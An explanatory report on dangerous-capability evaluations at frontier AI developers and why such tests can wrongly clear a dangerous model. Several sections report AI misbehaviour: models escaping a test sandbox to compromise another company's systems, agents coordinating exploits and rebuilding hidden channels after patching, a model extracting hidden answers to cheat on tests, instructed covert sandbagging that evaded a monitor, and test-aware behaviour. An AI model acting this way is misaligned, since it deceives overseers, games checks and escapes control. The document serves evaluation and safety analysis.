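# Accountability When Dangerous AI Models Are Wrongly Cleared for Release

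## What does it mean to clear a dangerous model by mistake?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities before release. In these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, evaluators check whether a model could, for instance, guide an amateur through making a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems without human help. The developer uses the results to decide how dangerous the model is. This risk classification determines what the model refuses to do, who may use it, how closely the company monitors its use, and how well the company secures it against theft.

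In a false negative, the developer classifies a model below a level of danger it has reached, then uses or releases it with too little protection. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks, which set out how they test for danger and what they do about it, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that wants to sell the model also chooses the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision. The people who would bear the harm mostly see a published summary.

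### From threat model to release

Evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and what stands in their way now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access that the actor already has, and AI can add rungs. The same model might lift a trained virologist to the gate and leave a novice far below it, so nobody can say whether a model is dangerous without specifying the actor and the harm. OpenAI limits its own framework to harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

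Next the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The shorthand CB-1 and CB-2 for these thresholds comes from the company's reports on individual models, not from the policy itself.

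| Level | What the model can do | What the developer plans in response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training enough help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
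| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The same as for High biology, plus safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same halt |
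| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy weapons of catastrophic potential | At least its "ASL-3" protections: filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls, attack testing, security against theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stands in for scarce world-class specialists, so that a well-funded team could take a novel weapon from design to dissemination | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and warnings to policymakers about likely attack paths |

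OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. It sometimes adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, its evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways a developer can use such tests to argue that a model's risk is low. The developer can show that the new model performs worse than one already judged safe. It can show that the model fails at some skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts consider a bottleneck. Or it can simulate much of an attack, with and without the model, and measure the difference. Comparing the model with an older one takes the least effort, but if the older classification was a false negative,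 the new one rests on the same mistake. A mistake can carry over in a similar way at OpenAI, which ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures on models distilled or fine-tuned from one that it placed below High.

Classifying a model takes judgment as well as test scores. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, which found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. Someone has to decide whether a much better protocol on paper amounts to meaningful help in creating a weapon. At OpenAI, the results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which combines them with what the company calls holistic judgment.

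If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards that covers how the harm could occur, which measures block each path to it, how well those measures work and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on risk.

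A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so clearing a model for internal use is the same kind of decision as clearing it for public release. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Four possible outcomes

| | The model has reached the threshold | The model has not reached it |
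|---|---|---|
| Developer classifies it at or above the threshold | Correct: stronger safeguards apply | False positive: unnecessary cost and restriction |
| Developer classifies it below the threshold | False negative: a dangerous model with too little protection | Correct: lighter safeguards suffice |

Nobody can directly check whether a model is dangerous, because the thresholds describe what would happen if certain people used it for certain ends, and evaluators see only a sample of that.

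A false positive is also easier to notice than a false negative, because it annoys people at once. Researchers meet refusals, engineers wait for approvals, and, as CSIS stresses for cybersecurity, defenders may lose a tool they need before attackers get it. A false negative can go unnoticed for months, because a dangerous ability does no visible harm until somebody uses it. The absence of an incident is therefore weak evidence that the classification was right. An incident doesn't prove a false negative either, since safeguards can fail on a correctly classified model.

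A correct classification can also become outdated. As people find better ways to prompt a model and connect it to better tools, it can do more even though its weights stay the same. OpenAI commits to watching for such advances and reassessing as needed.

### Three errors that leave a model under-protected

The simplest error is a *missed capability*, where the model can do something dangerous but the evaluators don't detect it. They may have prompted the model badly or mistaken a refusal for an inability. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum lists checks for refusal and sandbagging among good practices when a model scores low.

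A *misapplied threshold* occurs when evaluators find a dangerous ability, but the developer interprets the threshold, or the rule that attaches safeguards to it, in a way that triggers no safeguards. Vague wording makes this easy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A company could see its model enable a few gifted novices and still, in good faith, place it below High. The post also criticizes the word "automating" in the cyber threshold, since a model might multiply what human attackers can do well before it automates their work.

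The safeguard rules have the same weakness. OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for models with High cyber capability, but it describes the corresponding risk in terms of that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The dispute over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the safeguards are required only when both are present. Thresholds can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded CB-2, which had concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", so that a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company documents, records that Anthropic calls this a clarification. It may be one, but the same test results could plausibly meet one wording and not the other.

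With *overstated safeguards*, the classification is right but the protections are weaker than the developer claims. A filter might stop casual misuse but fail against a patient attacker, or monitoring might leave gaps. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. This gap would count as an overstatement only if OpenAI had told someone that the coverage was complete, and nothing in the post indicates that it had.

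A missed capability is the only error that is always a false negative in the strict sense. A developer can classify a model correctly and still clear it by mistake, either by misreading the safeguard rule or by overstating its safeguards. An auditor who rechecks only the classification will miss both mistakes.

A developer can also choose openly to lighten safeguards under its own rules. That choice may be objectionable, but it is not an error. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

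### "We found nothing" and "we can rule it out"

Suppose a threshold sits at level *T* on some scale of ability, the model's true ability is *c*, and the best performance evaluators drew out of it is *e*. Leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked test answers, *e* cannot exceed *c*. "We found no dangerous capability" means that *e* < *T*, while "we can rule it out" is the stronger claim that *c* < *T*. To support the stronger claim, the developer must show that *e* + *g* < *T*, where the margin *g* is the most that better prompting, better tools or hidden ability could add. How many clean tests would justify a given margin is a statistical question. Without some margin, a clean result depends as much on how well the evaluators tested the model as on what the model can do.

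OpenAI accepts that any one-time effort to elicit a model's abilities gives only a lower bound, so a model can test below the threshold and still be above it. Yet its framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model lacks High capability, and to recommend no further action, when the automated tests stay under their preset scores. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but the passage gives no margin for it.

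Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer. The company dropped it in 2024 because, according to the policy's change log, the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. This shifted the burden of proof, since evaluators could no longer rely on clean results from a fixed list of tests. Anthropic has since completely rewritten the policy, and the current version centres on arguments that the remaining risk is low.

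When a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, it can act as though the model has. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have been under lighter protection for more than three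 weeks.

Under the precaution, some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new rules, while many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This can still be worthwhile for a developer that fears a false negative, because safeguards take time to build and a model's abilities may become clear only after the damage is done. The standard's weakness is that "cannot rule out" specifies no probability. A developer could invoke it at 2% or at 60%, and could avoid having to defend a classification by leaving the question unsettled.

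### Honest, careless and misleading

A model may pass its biology tests and later turn out to help novices build a weapon. Clearing it was an honest error if the developer used the best methods of the day and published their limits, and somebody invented a technique six months later that brought the ability out. It was careless if the evaluators tested a copy of the model that refused most questions, and nobody checked for this because the launch date was close. If the developer had a worrying result from an internal trial and published only the clean ones, its statement was misleading.

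The false negative and the harm are the same whether the developer made an honest error, was careless or misled others, but the response should differ. After an honest error, the priority should be to correct it quickly by reclassifying the model, strengthening safeguards, warning those affected and improving the tests. Heavy punishment for honest errors could lead developers to test less thoroughly or publish less, although there is a separate argument that whoever profits from a risky product should pay for the damage it causes, even if they are blameless. Carelessness should be penalized by comparing the developer's conduct with what a competent developer would have done. A misleading statement is wrong even if the model proves harmless, because regulators, customers and the public rely on what developers tell them. All of this applies equally to misapplied thresholds and overstated safeguards.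 The cases look alike from outside, and the developer holds the test logs, drafts and messages that would distinguish them.

### What accountability requires

Holding a developer to account requires someone who must answer for the decision, a standard to judge it by, a way to discover the error, and a consequence. The two frameworks are clearest about who decides, and their standards are much less definite. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what good risk assessment is, which is one reason it would prefer third parties to judge every developer's arguments. Both companies address legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks as California and EU law define them.

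Discovering a mistaken clearance is even harder. OpenAI promises to bring in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants it and when this is feasible. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Its policy expressly limits that review to procedure, not outcomes, so Anthropic could pass with a wrongly cleared model on the market. Both companies promise "appropriate and proportional" corrective action when a report of noncompliance proves true. But noncompliance means breaking the framework's rules, and a developer can clear a dangerous model without breaking any.

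## Why do evaluations miss dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards?

A safety framework is only as good as its tests. People outside the company can sometimes see where those tests fall short from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity, is unusually useful because it openly describes where the tests were weak.

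### Weak elicitation

Evaluators see only the capabilities they manage to draw out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of software bugs. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the jump was unusually large. Barnett and Thiergart suspect that newer models, trained to act as agents, may depend less on scaffolding, though they are very uncertain about this.

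Refusals can also make a capable model look safe. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how involved in making a biological weapon. Astra's raw score was 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Leaving out the 16 questions that made the difference, which is how the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio handles refusals in its own tests, would give roughly 86%.

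Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability. A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses. OpenAI did this for its newer biology tests, and the scores changed little. When predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both below the warning threshold of 0.75. On a protein test, the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Better elicitation therefore doesn't always uncover a hidden ability, because sometimes the model can't do the task.

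Outsiders should be suspicious of a low score that is reported without a refusal rate or based on a single attempt per task. They should also ask why a new model does worse than its predecessor. Astra scored zero on an older protein-binding test on which GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, had scored 7.6%. That may reflect a problem with the test as much as a gap in Astra's biology ability, and OpenAI has since retired the test.

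How thoroughly evaluators must elicit a model's capabilities depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. This is possible in principle, since a developer can retrain its model and most attackers can't, at least while the weights stay secret. For a model acting on its own, the standard is much harder to meet, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator found.

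### Threats that no test covers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a formula for how gaps in testing affect detection. Suppose danger runs along a single scale and a model has passed the threshold by a distance *d*. If the tests in that stretch detect danger at a constant rate *k*, the chance that evaluators notice the crossing is 1 − exp(−*kd*). With *kd* = 1, the chance is 63%. With half as much testing it is 39%, and with no tests in that stretch it is zero. In this model, tests of abilities below the threshold don't raise the chance. Real threats don't line up on one scale, and nobody has measured *k* for an actual set of tests, so the formula can't be used to calculate a real detection rate. It does explain why a long list of evaluations can be poor protection if most of them test abilities below the threshold.

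Outsiders can often find gaps in testing by comparing the threats in a developer's framework with its list of tests. OpenAI's framework puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, but the ten automated tests for that category in Astra's system card are all about biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses those results as indicators for the whole category. The ten tests could miss a model's unusual skill in chemistry.

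Evaluators also tend to write tests for things that have already gone wrong. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that checks whether a model will attack infrastructure outside its assigned task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a test around software supply chain attacks after models had carried out such attacks on real open-source projects. These tests are sensible, but they come too late for the first incident. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of its published measurements captures how often agents contact other agents working for the same user, although its staff had noticed this happening.

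### Tests that stand in for the real task

Nobody can ethically ask a model to help release a pathogen, so evaluators test a related task instead. A good score on that task may not carry over to the real one. Across the two biology studies that CSIS cites, for example, AI helped novices write a protocol but had no significant effect on laboratory work, so a test of protocol writing could overstate the danger.

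The same weakness can produce a false negative. OpenAI relied on four prediction tasks, including the coronavirus one, to decide that Astra had not reached Critical in biology. It says setting a warning line was difficult for three of them, and it chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the protein task, OpenAI argues that predicting the effect of small changes is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that predicts badly probably has limited ability to design. This argument is reasonable for a model that designs by prediction, but weaker for one that helps experts in some other way, such as by running their software or speeding up their trial and error.

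Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of OpenAI's four tasks. But when SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the time and computing limits. These results don't put Astra at Critical, but they show that progress in biology looked flat or substantial depending on the proxy. When two proxies for roughly the same ability diverge, a developer should have to explain why it trusts the one showing less progress.

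### Short testing time

OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without their guidance. Astra took 29 hours to find a way in, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then realized that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the real product, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

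Outside testers usually get less time than the developer's own staff. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. AISI couldn't complete its planned tests of how well monitoring works when the model acts as an agent. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see such attacks. Lack of time may not explain the difference, since the targets and set-ups may also have differed. But with only Irregular's results as evidence, a classification below Critical would have looked defensible.

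Outsiders can check the number of days of testing most easily. A graph of performance against computing effort is more informative, if the developer publishes one, because a curve still climbing when the test stops means the final score understates the model's capability.

### Models that recognize the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. OpenAI designed the run to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the awareness seems to have increased along with ordinary gains in ability.

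The 2026 figures vary a great deal with the setting:

- In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort Astra's rate was 50.6%.
- When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations.
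- *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks in robot control, found 19% when the model answered a single prompt and 6% when it controlled the robot step by step.

These counts also leave out any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read the model's internal activity found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced awareness in 0.8%.

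The evidence conflicts on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. In the 2025 study, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misbehavior, mainly cooperation with misuse. But the company offered a harmless explanation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may ask "is this a test?" as part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

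Other results suggest that awareness of being tested has a small effect on behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing test-related reasoning hardly changed the answers of open-weight models. When OpenAI excluded every case in its coding tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra kept its advantage over Sol on serious misbehavior. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. AISI faced this problem with Astra, which attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of one test, often while considering that the environment might be fake. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so a developer can't rely on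 a reassuring result from somebody else's model.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how a model chooses to behave. For a missed capability, the relevant worry is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it has ever sandbagged unprompted. But if the monitor finds no sandbagging, that is much weaker evidence that a low score is accurate when the model is Astra than when it is Sol.

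An outsider who can't read the chain of thought is unlikely to notice any of this. Apollo couldn't read it for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. The best public sign may be what the testers are willing to conclude. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing window. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

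### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

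Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
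|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Scoring a cheat as a failure probably understates ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for stealing the answer. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support it.

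Cheating doesn't always change a score this much. Anthropic found 11 problems on BrowseComp, a test of web research, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right. Its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Developers have to look for cheating to find it, usually by reading transcripts. That is how OpenAI discovered that early versions of one model had worked out, from the name of a variable in the test environment, that each question had exactly one right answer. A developer that reports a score for a long, difficult task in a system card should therefore also report how many cheating attempts the evaluators found and how they scored them. If the developer doesn't mention cheating, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found none or didn't look for it.

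### Abilities added after release

Better scaffolds can make a classification outdated, and so can fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples that can add skills or remove refusals. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a developer releases the weights, or somebody steals them, attackers are in much the same position as the evaluators. The developer then no longer has the advantage in access that made its tests more thorough than an attacker's efforts.

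Groups of agents are harder to plan for than single agents. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, so a test of one agent would have measured something different. Agents may also start cooperating without being set up to. CSIS recounts that weeks before the Hugging Face attack, models in training at OpenAI faced tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents recreated their communication channel within days. OpenAI says it is still developing evaluations for this kind of behavior.

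New products are the easiest of these changes to see from outside. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added to the system card an appendix about "dots," always-on agents powered by the same model. When a developer puts a tested model to a new use like this, the obvious question is which tests it reran.

### When testers overestimate the danger

Evaluations can also overstate danger. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it crossed three of four warning lines, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be very informative. It says that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. If they do, the High classification will have been a false positive that OpenAI deliberately accepted as a precaution.

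Test answers can also leak into training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, which suggests leakage had exaggerated a real ability.

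None of this offsets the underestimates. A developer that is too cautious about biology gains no protection against an ability it missed in cybersecurity.

### Why safeguard tests can mislead

Tests of safeguards have to account for attackers who keep trying. Developers often report an average, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of attacks that it resists, but these averages are of little use for judging whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of getting through at least once in 15 attempts, and about an 88% chance in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn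 from their failures, which raises their chance of success, and developers can ban accounts that keep attacking, which lowers it.

Across 1,810 selected attacks, the security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. That's a large improvement. The 8.5% figure is also far more useful than 99.79% because it accounts for repeated attempts, although the two figures come from tests that used different attacks and aren't directly comparable. But 8.5% is an average over many scenarios. Every scenario might be slightly vulnerable, or about one in twelve might fail nearly every time, which would be much better for an attacker who can choose the scenario.

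The attacks used in a test also become outdated. OpenAI took one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from attacks on its earlier models, which naturally did worse on it than Astra. To check that Astra hadn't only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an automated attacker that it had kept out of training. This is good practice, but one unfamiliar attacker is a small sample of what the public will try. The public can also keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, whereas AISI said that limited time had restricted the depth of its work on whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether the model could actually do so and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

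Monitoring can fail even when it detects the problem. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal services. A specialized monitor that could see everything the model did caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, because it sometimes gave an incident too low a priority to page the security team. Testing only the specialized monitor would have produced an excellent result for a safeguard that OpenAI doesn't use. AISI also found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated cyber tasks. If the same thing happened in ordinary use, any safeguard that relies on those summaries would lack the input it needs.

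Safeguard tests can also understate protection. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the public product's filters, so a jailbreak that works in the test may fail against the product. OpenAI also argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so one bad answer is unlikely to be enough. That argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where a single working exploit may be enough. To judge a claim that safeguards are sufficient, an outsider would want to know how many attempts the testers made, how the worst scenario turned out, and whether they attacked the complete system that customers use.

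## How much testing does a clean result need?

Even evaluators who elicit a model's abilities well may run too few attempts to see a rare success. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that an ability is absent as a one-sided statistical test. Evaluators first assume that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at some rate *p*₀ or higher, and they may call the ability absent only if their results would be very unlikely under that assumption. The paper applies the test to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative results had too little data to support the accompanying policy claims.

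### The zero-success bound

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run with no successes excludes a success rate of *p*₀ at significance level α only if (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ α. At the usual level of 0.05, evaluators need 299 consecutive failures to exclude a rate of 1% and 2,995 to exclude 0.1%. At that level, *n* consecutive failures exclude rates above about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for complications they have not yet seen in any patient. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the classic warning that zero events don't show zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

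Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 0.5% and evaluators give it 60 attempts. They will see no successes about 74% of the time. Someone who later makes 500 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Even if the evaluators did everything else right, 60 failures rule out only success rates above 4.9%, at 95% confidence.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates how quickly this gets worse as the behavior gets rarer.

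| True rate | Chance that 520 trials show nothing | Chance that 2,100 trials show nothing | Chance that 10,000 trials show nothing | Clean trials needed to exclude the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public safety benchmarks that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight have enough items to rule out a 1% rate, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. Most of them test whether a model gives harmful answers rather than whether it has a dangerous skill, but the same arithmetic applies.

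The more times an attacker can try, the lower the success rate evaluators need to rule out. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of even one success, evaluators need about 58 times as many clean trials as the attacker has tries, or about 29,200 trials for 500 tries. The attacker also has to recognize a success. In cybersecurity, an attacker can check whether an exploit works by running it, so even a very low success rate can be dangerous. Somebody with 500 biology protocols can't easily tell which one works, and trying each could take weeks in a laboratory.

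The 95% describes how often the method gives a valid bound over many repeated tests, not the probability that this model is safe. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point when it derives the same figure of 2,995 for detecting AI-written text. Evaluators must also fix the number of trials in advance. If they see a success at trial 50, adjust the set-up and start counting again, the 5% error rate no longer holds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential test that lets evaluators check results as they arrive. When the ability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

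Testing several abilities increases the number of trials needed for each. If a model sits right at the limit on ten abilities, and evaluators test each independently at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten. Ruling out a 1% rate then takes 528 trials per ability instead of 299.

### Correlated trials and weak elicitation

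Evaluators usually write a few templates and vary the wording rather than write 299 unrelated prompts, so a model that fails one prompt will probably fail others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each template family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. A clean result would then let evaluators rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%. They would need about 1,017 such prompts to rule out rates above 1%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

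An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has also run only one independent trial. Counting it as a hundred would make the result look far more conclusive than it is. Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early model, it drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Outsiders can use this to estimate the rate per prompt, which Kaur puts between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is what users face.

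Weak elicitation loosens the bound further. Suppose evaluators succeed one-fifth as often as a skilled attacker would. Their 299 clean trials then rule out only attacker success rates above about 5%, and they would need about 1,500 to rule out rates above 1%. If the model deliberately fails every attempt, no number of trials can rule out either.

Evaluators can measure this problem with a positive control, a model that they know has the ability. If their procedure brings out the ability in only half of its runs on that model, a failure to bring it out in the new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. A positive control can still mislead if the new model recognizes the test and the reference model doesn't.

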